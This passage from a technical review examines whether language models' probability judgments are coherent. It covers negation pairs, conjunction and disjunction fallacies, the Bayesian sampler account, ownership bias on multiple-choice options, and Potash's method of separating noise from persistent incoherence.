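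"The label is not X" and "the label is Y or Z" describe the same event, but the models gave them different probabilities. The average absolute difference was 0.060 for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen's first-token probabilities, and both models tended to give "Y or Z" the lower probability. Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability, predicts the opposite, because naming the alternatives should make them seem more likely.

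Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low for "Y or Z" as well as for "not X", so the word "not" cannot be the only problem. Part of the shortfall comes from the readout, because the "yes" and "no" tokens together had less than 0.8 of the probability for 30% of the "Y or Z" questions. Excluding these questions reduced the mean deviation of P(X) + P(Y or Z) from 0.343 to 0.278, which is still large.

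A general preference for the word "no" may also contribute. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When he replaced a neutral choice between two options with a yes/no question in English, the models chose the option corresponding to "no" 31% to 203% more often. When he asked whether they *disagreed*, which made "no" correspond to the other option, four of the five still moved towards "no". He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. A preference for "no" would lower all three of Qwen's averages, as in the table, but it does not by itself explain why the averages for "not X" and "Y or Z" fell furthest.

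The battery also tested the other rules that connect the ten answers. Except in the fourth row, the figures are mean absolute deviations.

| Rule | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) + P(Y or Z) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| P(Y or Z) = P(Y) + P(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| P(Y) is at most P(not X) and P(Y or Z) | 8.4% of checks broken by more than 0.05 | 14.5% of checks broken by more than 0.05 |
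| The yes/no question and "Which label applies?" give X the same probability | 0.091 | 0.131 |

A good score on negation did not guarantee a good score on other rules. Jev's deviations were more than twice as large as on negation when a rule added the probabilities of separate labels. Its probabilities for "Which label applies?" always sum to 1, but they do not match its yes/no probabilities, and rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 did not bring the two closer. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule.

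Putting all ten questions in one request did not reduce Jev's deviation on negation pairs either, which stayed at 0.064. Jev's answers changed no more than they did when the same request was repeated. Combining questions in one request had almost removed GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on stock returns.

### Negated, narrower and broader claims

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested language models on uncertain claims, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims, then a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each. Freedman and Toni checked these by hand and avoided versions that were too easy. For example, adding that left-handers are also twice as tall would make the claim more specific, but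 almost any model would rate it less likely.

They used 400 claims, or 100 for GPT-4o, and obtained probabilities in four ways. In the first two, the model stated a probability, with or without the instruction "Let's think step by step", and they averaged five replies. In the third, the model wrote arguments for and against the claim and rated their strength, and a formula combined the ratings. In the fourth, used only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they took the five most likely tokens for the stated number and averaged their values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if "95" has a probability of 0.80 and "90" has 0.18, the result is about 94.

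The table gives the results for stated probabilities without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Claim and negation off by more than 0.10 | Specific version got a lower probability | General version got a higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 60% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 59% | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78% | 55% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 66% | 45% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 62% | 79% |
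| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 63% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 66% | 74% |

The last two columns make the models look less coherent than they were. Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures, arguing that their specific and general versions always differed in likelihood from the original. But the rules of probability allow equality, and ties are common when models state round numbers. The negation column does not have this problem, and no model did well on it.

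The readout method made little difference on average. The share of claims and negations that were off by more than 0.10 was 72% for direct answers, 73% with step-by-step reasoning and 71% with arguments. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the share was 58% and 55% when averaging over the number tokens. All four methods rely on numbers that the model writes or is about to write, so they differ less from one another than Qwen's stated numbers differ from the probability of its "yes" token.

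Averaging five replies removes some of the random variation between them, but Freedman and Toni did not measure how much remained. They also had no paraphrase control, so some of the failures may reflect sensitivity to wording in general.

### Negation in next-word predictions

The tests so far used models trained to answer questions. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested twelve Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all trained only to predict text. Their framework, ModelLog, compares a model's predictions for a word such as "dog" after "A golden retriever is a" and after "A golden retriever is not a". The word should be an acceptable continuation in exactly one of the two sentences.

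An acceptable word such as "dog" can have a low raw probability because many other words could also follow. ModelLog therefore multiplies the word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations. If about fifty words are plausible and "dog" has a probability of 0.02, its rescaled probability is about 0.5.

If *a* and *b* are the rescaled probabilities in the two sentences, ModelLog treats them as independent, so the probability that exactly one continuation is acceptable is

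*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*.

A model passes if this value is above 0.5, which is what a model with no information would score. Rearranging the formula shows that this happens only when one of the probabilities is above 0.5 and the other is below it. Failing is therefore equivalent to answering "yes" to both or "no" to both in Li and colleagues' test.

The models passed the test on only 16% to 23% of examples, far below the 50% expected from random probabilities. A word that was likely after "is a" also tended to be likely after "is not a". The scores stayed low when Richardson and colleagues changed the rescaling method, and they hardly varied with model size. Gemma 3 scored 18.5% with 270 million parameters and 19.2% with 12 billion.

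Larger models did worse on two other rules. The first was that if "dog" is acceptable after "A golden retriever is a", the broader word "mammal" should be too. Gemma 3's score on this rule fell from 80% for the smallest model to 45% for the largest. The second rule involved chains of two such facts, and Gemma 3's score on it fell from 81% to 40%. Llama and Qwen models showed similar declines.

These declines do not show that larger models reason worse, as Richardson and colleagues caution. After "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", the smallest Gemma gave "flea" a rescaled probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78. The largest gave "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. "Flea" is the more informative answer, and a model that gives it a high probability has little left for "insect". The claims "it is a flea" and "it is an insect" can both be true, but the raw predictions have to share one total, and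 the rescaling corrects for this only roughly.

The same doubt applies to the negation scores, though less strongly, because the two predictions come from different sentences and do not compete directly. ModelLog shows that "not" has too little effect on what these models predict. It does not measure the probability a trained assistant would assign to the claim, and it has no paraphrase control.

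### Negation or any change of wording?

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Jin, 2026), a later study, did include a paraphrase control. Imel and Jin tested Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B on 24 invented situations with exactly two outcomes, such as a box that holds either a red or a blue token. Each model played a member of a group. The prompt gave it a current probability for the claim, the probabilities of four other members and, in half the cases, a reliable record of the outcome. For the opposite claim, Imel and Jin replaced every probability *p* in the prompt with 1 − *p*, so the model's two stated probabilities should sum to 1.

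The mean deviation was two to ten times as large as the difference between paraphrases, so rewording alone probably does not explain it. Noise between repeats did not explain it either, because most of the deviation remained when the researchers averaged 80 replies to each question on a subset of the situations. The paraphrases are an imperfect control because they left the numbers in the prompt unchanged, whereas the opposite claim changed them all, and the models may have handled some numbers worse than others.

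Most pairs were coherent when the record was visible. Qwen3-4B's answers summed to exactly 1 in 215 of 288 pairs, but its mean deviation was 0.17, so the other quarter must have been off by about two thirds on average. Describing the second outcome as "not red" instead of "blue" increased the mean deviation for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma. The word "not" caused only part of the incoherence, as in Li and colleagues' battery.

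Imel and Jin also wrote negations of 48 real claims from fact-checkers and tested Qwen3-4B on the pairs. The mean deviation was 0.33. For claims that the fact-checkers had refuted, the average of *s* + *n* − 1 was 0.02, but the mean absolute deviation was 0.29, so large errors in both directions almost cancelled out.

Other results suggest that rewording can matter as much as negation. Li and colleagues cite an audit of Jev on topic classification in which negation caused no larger deviations than a paraphrase did. In their own tests, Jev's probabilities for two wordings of the same complement differed by 0.060, about as much as its deviation of 0.064 on negation pairs. In the forecasting tests described earlier, o1-mini failed the paraphrase check almost as often as the negation check, so sensitivity to wording could explain most of its negation failures.

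The models seem to understand opposites. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put numbers from 0 to 100 on probability words. The models' average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96, compared with 85 for people. But this test used single words and didn't ask the models to assess any claim.

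More capable models can still mishandle negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 40% of the time. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. The study tested answers rather than probabilities, and some repeats may be reasonable guesses at what the user meant to ask, since few people would ask a question like the one about Spain.

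There is much less evidence about the probabilities of the most capable models. The models in the tests above were mostly small or had not learned to answer questions, and Qwen3.8-27B ran without reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied complementarity almost perfectly, but GPT-5.1 did much worse on the prediction-market questions described earlier. So a model's score on a negation test can depend heavily on the task, and a good result on short, self-contained questions may not hold for a system that searches the web before each answer.

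## Conjunctions, disjunctions and implied claims

People often break the conjunction rule, which is that two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an outspoken woman called Linda who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Many people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although anyone who is both must be a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. A common explanation is that people judge how well each statement fits the description, and "feminist" fits it well.

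A model commits a *single* conjunction fallacy when it assigns "A and B" a higher probability than one of its parts, and a *double* one when it assigns it a higher probability than each part. It commits a *disjunction fallacy* when it assigns "A or B" a lower probability than A alone or B alone.

Some apparent fallacies may be misunderstandings. Someone who sees both statements about Linda side by side might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and the rule doesn't apply to that reading. Asking about each statement separately makes this misreading less likely. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that people still commit the fallacy when researchers reword the task to prevent the misreading, so it can't explain every case.

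### Familiar and fresh questions

Language models may get the Linda problem right from memory, since the problem is famous and probably appears in their training data along with the correct answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered version in which the description already says that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement, so the second is certain. The paper uses OpenAI's o1 to show how familiarity with a puzzle can lead a model to answer an easier version incorrectly.

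Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, the typed-decision model from the negation tests, on an original and an adapted conjunction problem in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* In both versions, Jev had to decide whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. It chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original and wrongly in all 500 to the adaptation. For the adaptation, it gave the correct option an average probability of less than 3%.

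The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev chose wrongly in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven, and in two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. The 54% therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote, and collecting more responses to the same scenarios would not make it more general. Jev also saw both options together, so some of its errors could come from reading "has this occupation" as "has only this occupation".

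Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 20 new profiles and asked for probabilities instead of a choice. For each profile, Jhang asked about a fitting claim A, an unlikely claim B, "B and A" and "B or A", either in four separate calls or in a single call. One profile describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club.

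The main measure was P(A and B) − P(B), which should never be positive. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings, it was on average 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher with separate calls than with a single call. This does not necessarily mean that separate calls produced more fallacies, since a change from −6 to −3 points, for example, breaks no rule. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high setting, the average was below zero even with separate calls. Individual answers could still have broken the rule, but Jhang tested averages rather than the share of violations.

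Results like these are hard to interpret because a model may be able to apply a rule but fail to do so when the wording doesn't prompt it. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what a person or system does in a particular test. A model that fails on separate questions may still have the underlying ability, and Jev could have succeeded on the original problem without it.

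### GPT-5 and human judges

Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5 with people who had answered the same questions in a study that Huang and colleagues ran shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Each person gave 78 probabilities for Joe Biden or Donald Trump winning particular states. Six questions were about one candidate in one state, and the other 72 were conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional questions about two states, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Michigan.

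Imannezhad and colleagues told GPT-5 to take on the age, gender, education and home state of each of 553 participants in turn. They gave it the same instructions as the human participants, which asked for quick, intuitive estimates, and told it to answer as if the election had not yet happened. To imitate human memory, they let it see only the opening instructions and its seven most recent questions and answers. This produced 43,134 probabilities.

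| | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions with a fallacy | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| Share of those that were double | 0.5% | 37.0% |
| Disjunctions with a fallacy | 18.7% | 57.5% |
| Share of those that were double | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Average deviation from 1, Trump wins a state + Biden wins it | 0.00004 | 0.248 |
| Average deviation from 1, all four outcomes for two states | 0.001 | 1.250 |

GPT-5 was much more coherent than people on every measure. It gave Trump a probability 84 percentage points higher than Biden's in Montana but 39 points lower in Michigan, so its coherence did not come from answering 50% to everything.

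The memory window makes the complementarity result less impressive. The six single-state questions came first, and the window held seven answers. When GPT-5 gave a probability for Biden winning Ohio after one for Trump, the earlier number was still in the window, and GPT-5 could subtract it from 100. People also had these questions close together, so the comparison with them is reasonably fair, but the result does not show that GPT-5 would be as coherent in separate sessions.

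The conjunction test is stricter because, after the first seven of the 72 two-state questions, GPT-5's context no longer included any of its single-state answers. It had to give a probability for "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan" without seeing its answer for either state, and it broke the rule in almost a fifth of cases. Imannezhad and colleagues did not test other window lengths.

Small errors could explain why nearly all of GPT-5's fallacies were single. On average it put Biden's probability of winning at about 0.70 in Michigan and 0.32 in Ohio. State results tend to move together, and if Biden won Ohio he would almost certainly win Michigan, so a sensible probability of winning both is only slightly below 0.32. An answer of 0.33 would be a single fallacy, while a double fallacy would require a much larger error, an answer above 0.70.

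Imannezhad and colleagues also found that simulated participants who committed more conjunction fallacies committed more disjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.03 among people. They suggest that one mechanism produces both errors and compare this mechanism to an early model of human judgment based on the mathematics of quantum theory. That model allows single fallacies but not double ones. They add that the correlation could be an artefact of GPT-5's low error rates.

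There is also a simple arithmetic explanation. Coherent probabilities satisfy

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B),

which rearranges to

P(A and B) − P(A) = P(B) − P(A or B).

If a model's answers satisfy this equation and its probability for "A and B" is 0.02 higher than for A, then its probability for "A or B" must be 0.02 lower than for B. Every conjunction fallacy would come with a disjunction fallacy of the same size, so the two rates would be equal. GPT-5's rates were 18.8% and 18.7%. The equation could therefore explain the correlation between the rates without quantum theory. So could the choice of states, which strongly affected both rates, because combining two sets of states would raise the correlation.

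To check whether GPT-5 did well because it knew the election result, the researchers asked 100 of the simulated participants about unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028. The rates fell further, to 12.9% for conjunctions and 14.7% for disjunctions, so knowledge of the result does not explain the low rates.

### Stronger evidence and lower probabilities

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) mainly tests for optimism in models' probabilities, but it also includes two other tests, run on five models. The first checked the conjunction rule on ten sets of questions. The second checked *dose-response*, meaning that a probability should keep rising or falling as evidence in one direction gets stronger. Each scenario had four versions with increasingly strong evidence, and a reversal is a step between versions at which the probability moved the wrong way.

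| Model | Conjunction rule broken | Dose-response reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The pattern was similar in other languages. Across ten languages, Sonnet, Haiku and Gemini broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 15% of cases and had reversal rates of 26% to 47%. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the training that models receive after learning to predict text corrects errors in a single comparison more easily than errors across a series of steps.

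The two columns measure different things, since breaking the conjunction rule is always incoherent but a dose-response reversal usually isn't. If one version of a scenario says a student has completed five practice papers and the next says ten, no rule of probability requires the second student to have the better chance of passing, because the two probabilities are conditional on different facts. A forecaster might even think students who need ten papers are weaker. A reversal is therefore evidence of poor or unstable judgment, provided the added evidence really points in one direction.

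Noise may account for some reversals too. When two neighbouring versions should get nearly the same probability, small random changes can put them in the wrong order up to half the time. The five models had similar rates despite differing greatly in ability, perhaps because the same few scenarios caused errors in all of them. The conjunction results come from few comparisons, so 0% is compatible with a low but nonzero error rate.

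### Questions with two steps

Matta and colleagues used factual questions to test the product rule and the rule for implied claims. Their data came from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that need two steps. In a made-up example, "Who is married to the director of this film?" requires the director's name and then the name of the director's spouse. The researchers asked for three answers:

1. the answer to the whole question,
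2. the answer to the first step (who directed the film), and
3. the answer to the second step, with the correct director supplied.

The C1 measures use these answers in two ways. By the product rule, confidence in the whole answer should equal confidence in the correct first step multiplied by confidence in the second. Confidence in the second step should also be at least as high as confidence in the whole answer, because the second step is only part of the task.

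In the main experiment, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answered each question sixteen times. For the whole question and the second step, the researchers used the sampled frequency of the most common answer. They also obtained stated probabilities and a token probability, P(True), for the answers.

With sampled frequencies, the model was more confident in the whole answer than in the supposedly easier second step on 31.0% of questions. With stated probabilities, this happened on only 4.9%.

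| | Sampled frequency | Token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from the product rule | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.060 |
| Average deviation from 1, sum over different answers to one question | 0 | 4.132 | 5.055 |
| Calibration error | 0.251 | 0.700 | 0.778 |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.596 | 0.559 |

The stated probabilities seem far more coherent on the product rule and the implied step, but this is because most of them were close to 1. If a model gives 1.0 to every question, the product rule holds exactly:

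1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0.

The second step is also never less likely than the whole, since both get 1.0. More generally, a model that always states *p* deviates from the product rule by *p* − *p*², which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.0475 when *p* is 0.95. A model could therefore get an average below 0.060 by stating 0.95 every time, regardless of how the questions are related.

Matta and colleagues call this concentration of scores at the extremes *saturation*. The token probabilities were also saturated, which improved their results on the implied-step rule but not on the product rule, where they did about as badly as the sampled frequencies.

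On a separate set of 1,500 factual questions, the stated probabilities of the different answers to each question summed to about 6 on average, because the model gave nearly every answer it proposed a probability close to 1. Sampled frequencies always sum to 1 because they are shares of the same replies, which guarantees their 0 in the table. The stated probabilities would rank first on the product rule alone, even though they were the worst calibrated and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

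Matta and colleagues interpret the 31% as incoherence in the model that saturation had hidden. The figure probably overstates the incoherence, because supplying the correct first step can reasonably make a model less confident. Suppose Jones directed a film, but the model gives a 90% chance to Smith and 10% to Jones. It knows whom Smith married, so it answers the whole question with Smith's spouse and a confidence of 0.85. When the question supplies Jones's name, the model has little idea who the spouse is, and its best guess gets 0.30. The researchers would count a violation of the implied-step rule. They would also record a large deviation from the product rule, because 0.10 × 0.30 is 0.03, far below 0.85. The model is wrong about the director, but its probabilities could all come from one distribution.

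The size of this effect has a limit. Let *q* be the model's probability for the correct first step. The whole answer can be right in two ways. Either the correct first step holds, in which case the answer must also be right for the second step, or some other first step holds, which has a probability of 1 − *q*. A coherent model must therefore satisfy

confidence in the whole ≤ confidence in the second step + (1 − *q*).

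Checking this inequality would separate incoherence from factual mistakes. So would counting only questions where the model is almost certain of the correct first step. Potash avoids the difficulty by testing multi-step claims about fictional situations.

Noise is also a problem because a frequency of 0.80 based on sixteen replies has a standard error of 0.10, so two steps with the same underlying frequency will often appear in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues argue that sampling noise isn't responsible for the violations they found, because inconsistency between paraphrases grew when they increased the number of replies from four to sixteen. However, this evidence concerns paraphrases rather than the implied-step rule.

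They repeated the test on smaller samples with other models. Violation rates for the implied step ranged from 14% to 40% across the five models with results, which included Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Judging from the reported standard errors, each rate is based on about 14 to 40 questions, too few to rank the models. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its average deviation from the product rule, from 0.244 to 0.144.

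### Sums that should cancel

The tests so far count violations, but they don't reveal whether the errors follow a pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from research on people that does. They combined a model's answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent judge. One of them is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

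They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old models, on 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather in England, such as a day being rainy or cold, and half were about politics and society, such as Greece leaving the European Union.

In people, sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms average close to zero. Sums with one extra positive term come out too high, and those with two are about twice as far off. Zhu and Griffiths found the same relationship in all four models. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

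They also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, again as in people.

### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and Griffiths explain these patterns with the *Bayesian sampler*, a model of human judgment from 2020. On this account, a person who judges the chance of rain brings to mind a few cases, such as ten past days, and counts the rainy ones. Because a small sample can mislead, the person combines the count with a prior, an expectation held before looking at the sample. The simplest prior acts like a few extra imagined cases, half of them rainy and half dry. If *x* of *N* cases are rainy and the prior adds *β* cases on each side, the judgment is

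(*x* + *β*) / (*N* + 2*β*).

With three rainy days out of ten and *β* = 1, it is 4/12, or 0.33 instead of 0.30. If the person's underlying probability is *θ*, the average judgment over many samples is

*θ* × *N* / (*N* + 2*β*) + *β* / (*N* + 2*β*).

Every judgment therefore moves towards 0.5. The underlying probabilities are coherent, so their contributions to each sum cancel. If a sum has more positive terms than negative ones, the constant *β* / (*N* + 2*β*) remains once for each extra positive term. With *N* = 10 and *β* = 1, this constant is 1/12, or about 0.083.

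| Sum | Extra positive terms | Coherent judge | Bayesian sampler | Always answers 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 0 | 0.167 | 1 |

The sampler also predicts how much repeated judgments vary. When *θ* = 0.5, the number of rainy days often differs between samples of ten, and the judgments have a standard deviation of 0.13. When *θ* = 0.05, most samples contain zero or one rainy day, and the standard deviation falls to 0.06.

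It can produce conjunction fallacies if people draw fewer cases for complicated claims. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.05 for B and 0.04 for "A and B". If people draw ten cases for B and four for the conjunction, their average judgments are 0.125 and 0.193. The conjunction comes out higher because the prior has more influence when the sample is smaller.

### Does the sampler fit language models?

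A language model asked for the probability of rain doesn't obviously recall any rainy days. Zhu and Griffiths make the connection through de Finetti's theorem. If the items in a sequence are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect the sequence's probability, then predicting the next item is equivalent to inferring a hidden quantity from the earlier items and averaging over its possible values. They propose that the prompt corresponds to the earlier items and the event's probability to the hidden quantity.

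Words in a prompt are not exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge this and suggest that assuming exchangeability may still be useful at the level of meaning. The argument also assumes that a model that inferred a probability of 0.3 would write "0.3", but a model trained on text learns which numbers people write, and people may prefer round ones.

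The sums can also detect answers that lean towards the middle without identifying the cause. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a judge who answers 0.5 to everything shows the same pattern without drawing any samples. The rival theory they discuss, in which people sample cases without a prior but sometimes misread them, predicts it too. If each case has a chance *d* of being counted wrongly, the average judgment is (1 − 2*d*)*θ* + *d*, which has the same form as the sampler's formula. The pattern in the variation doesn't settle the cause either, because answers near 0 or 1 have less room to vary.

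Randomness in choosing tokens does not cause the deviations. At a temperature of 0, a model picks its most likely answer and hardly varies, yet the sums in Zhu and Griffiths's experiment were only slightly closer to zero than at a temperature of 1. If models do something like sampling, it must happen within the computation that produces the token probabilities, and Zhu and Griffiths did not examine that computation.

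Negations provide a stricter test. The sampler with a symmetric prior moves its estimates for a claim and its negation towards 50% by the same amount, so on average the two still sum to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama asked sixteen models for the probability of success and of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student passing an exam. The average sum was between 104% and 117% for fourteen of the models, about 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A symmetric prior can't produce any of these averages. An asymmetric prior could, but it would have to lean towards high numbers in the fourteen models and low numbers in the two Claude models.

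A pull towards 0.5 would explain only some of the results from Li and colleagues' three-label battery. It would explain why Jev's average was too high for single labels and too low, by about the same amount, for "Y or Z". But it can't explain why Jev's average for "not X" wasn't also too low, or why Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low for all three kinds of question.

Newer models also give answers that are hard to reconcile with a small sample. The lowest judgment the sampler can produce is *β* / (*N* + 2*β*), when none of the *N* cases fits the claim. With *β* = 1, GPT-6.1 Sol's 2% for the truck-driving birdwatcher would require at least 48 cases. A weaker prior would allow fewer cases, but would leave little pull towards 0.5. The sampler therefore summarises reasonably well how the 2024 models' answers leaned towards 0.5, but there is little evidence that it describes how language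 models produce probabilities.

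## Splitting a question into parts

In the ferry example, the probability computed from the weather was 0.62, but the direct answer was 0.70. Researchers have made similar comparisons with real models. They split a question by asking about each option of a multiple-choice question separately, computing a probability from the cases it depends on, or combining a model's earlier belief with the strength of new evidence. If they also know the truth, they can tell which estimate was better.

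### One question per option

If exactly one option of a multiple-choice question is correct, the options' probabilities should sum to 1. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on MMLU questions with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They measured this probability in three ways: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

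They also varied whether the option appeared as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message with the question. Averaged over the models, the four probabilities summed to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the readout, when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and to between about 135% and 243% when it came from the user. A total of 315% means an average confidence of about 79% per option, although only one of the four is correct.

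Presenting an answer as the model's own raised the model's confidence in it by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias*. GPT-5.2 showed it too, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. Models' common tendency to agree with their users would have had the opposite effect.

The totals for the model's own answers overstate its incoherence, because each of the four questions comes from a separate conversation in which the model has apparently given a different answer. If the model gets 80% of such questions right, its own reply is evidence for that answer, and it could give 80% to whichever reply appears in the conversation. The four probabilities would then sum to 320% without contradiction, since each is conditional on a different fact. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give a similar explanation,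 that the model trusts the process that normally produces its answers. An answer from an unknown user is weaker evidence, so the totals of 135% to 243% are harder to explain this way. Even there, the prompt introduced the question as one "with answer", which might suggest that the answer was right. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by not proposing an answer, and the probabilities of their three labels still summed to more than 1 for Jev and, using first-token probabilities, to less than 1 for Qwen3.8-27B.

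Much of the excess seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Since exactly a quarter of the options are correct, a model's expected calibration error is at least the distance between its average confidence and 25%. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an error of 0.021 with P(True), so its four probabilities must have summed to between 92% and 108% on average. After further training, and in the usual chat format, its error was 0.65. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Gemma's, with an error of 0.19, which would allow an average total as high as 176%.

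Regrouping the options is another way to run the test. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) merges some of the options in questions about images and compares the merged option's probability with the total probability of the options it replaced. The smallest base model was least inconsistent between the original and regrouped questions when it was most confident, as Jev was on negations.

### Rebuilding a probability from cases

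A researcher can also use the law of total probability to calculate a claim's probability from the possible cases. The research organization LawZero has proposed a system, Scientist AI, that would get some of its answers this way. Potash tested whether current models, without training for it, give the same answer this way as when asked directly.

In each of Potash's items, the model reads some records and has to infer a fact that they do not state. In one, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the records show how each source has done in the past. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open. From the records, the correct probabilities are:

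| Question | Correct probability |
|---|---|
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |
| Will the plant close? | 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307 |

The model answers each of these five questions in a separate call. The *residual* is the log-odds of its direct answer minus the log-odds of the probability computed from its other four answers, so a positive residual means the direct answer is higher than the computed probability. If a model got those four right but gave 0.35 as its direct answer, the residual would be −0.62 − (−0.81), or about +0.19.

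Other items concern which of three faults a pump has, or whether a claim with several steps is true. One such claim is that a publisher with a certain headquarters publishes an author who writes on certain subjects. Potash replaced all the names in these claims with invented ones so a model could not answer from memory. Some versions give every probability as a number, while others use only words such as "usually" and "most". These words stand for hidden numbers, so every question has a correct answer.

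### Separating noise from incoherence

A single residual does not reveal whether the model's judgments conflict or its answers just vary. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The analysis treats each residual as a fixed part that belongs to the item plus a random part that changes with the wording:

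residual = persistent part + noise.

In an invented example, one model's residuals on an item are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 in the three wordings, and another's are 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1. Their average sizes are similar, at 0.40 and 0.33, but the first model's direct answer is too high in every wording, while the second model's residuals average zero.

The variance between wordings estimates the noise:

noise² = average over items of the variance between the three residuals.

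The average of three residuals still contains a third of that variance, so Potash subtracts it:

persistent² = average over items of (mean residual)² − noise² / 3.

If every item behaved like the one above, the first model would have noise of 0.10 and persistent incoherence of √(0.16 − 0.0033), or 0.40. The second would have noise of 0.46, and the value under the square root would be negative, so Potash would set its persistent incoherence to zero.

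Potash ran each wording only once, so this noise includes the variation that would appear if an identical question were repeated. All three wordings also introduced every conditional question by telling the model to suppose that it had learned something "from a completely reliable check". If a model misunderstands that phrase, the error will look persistent.

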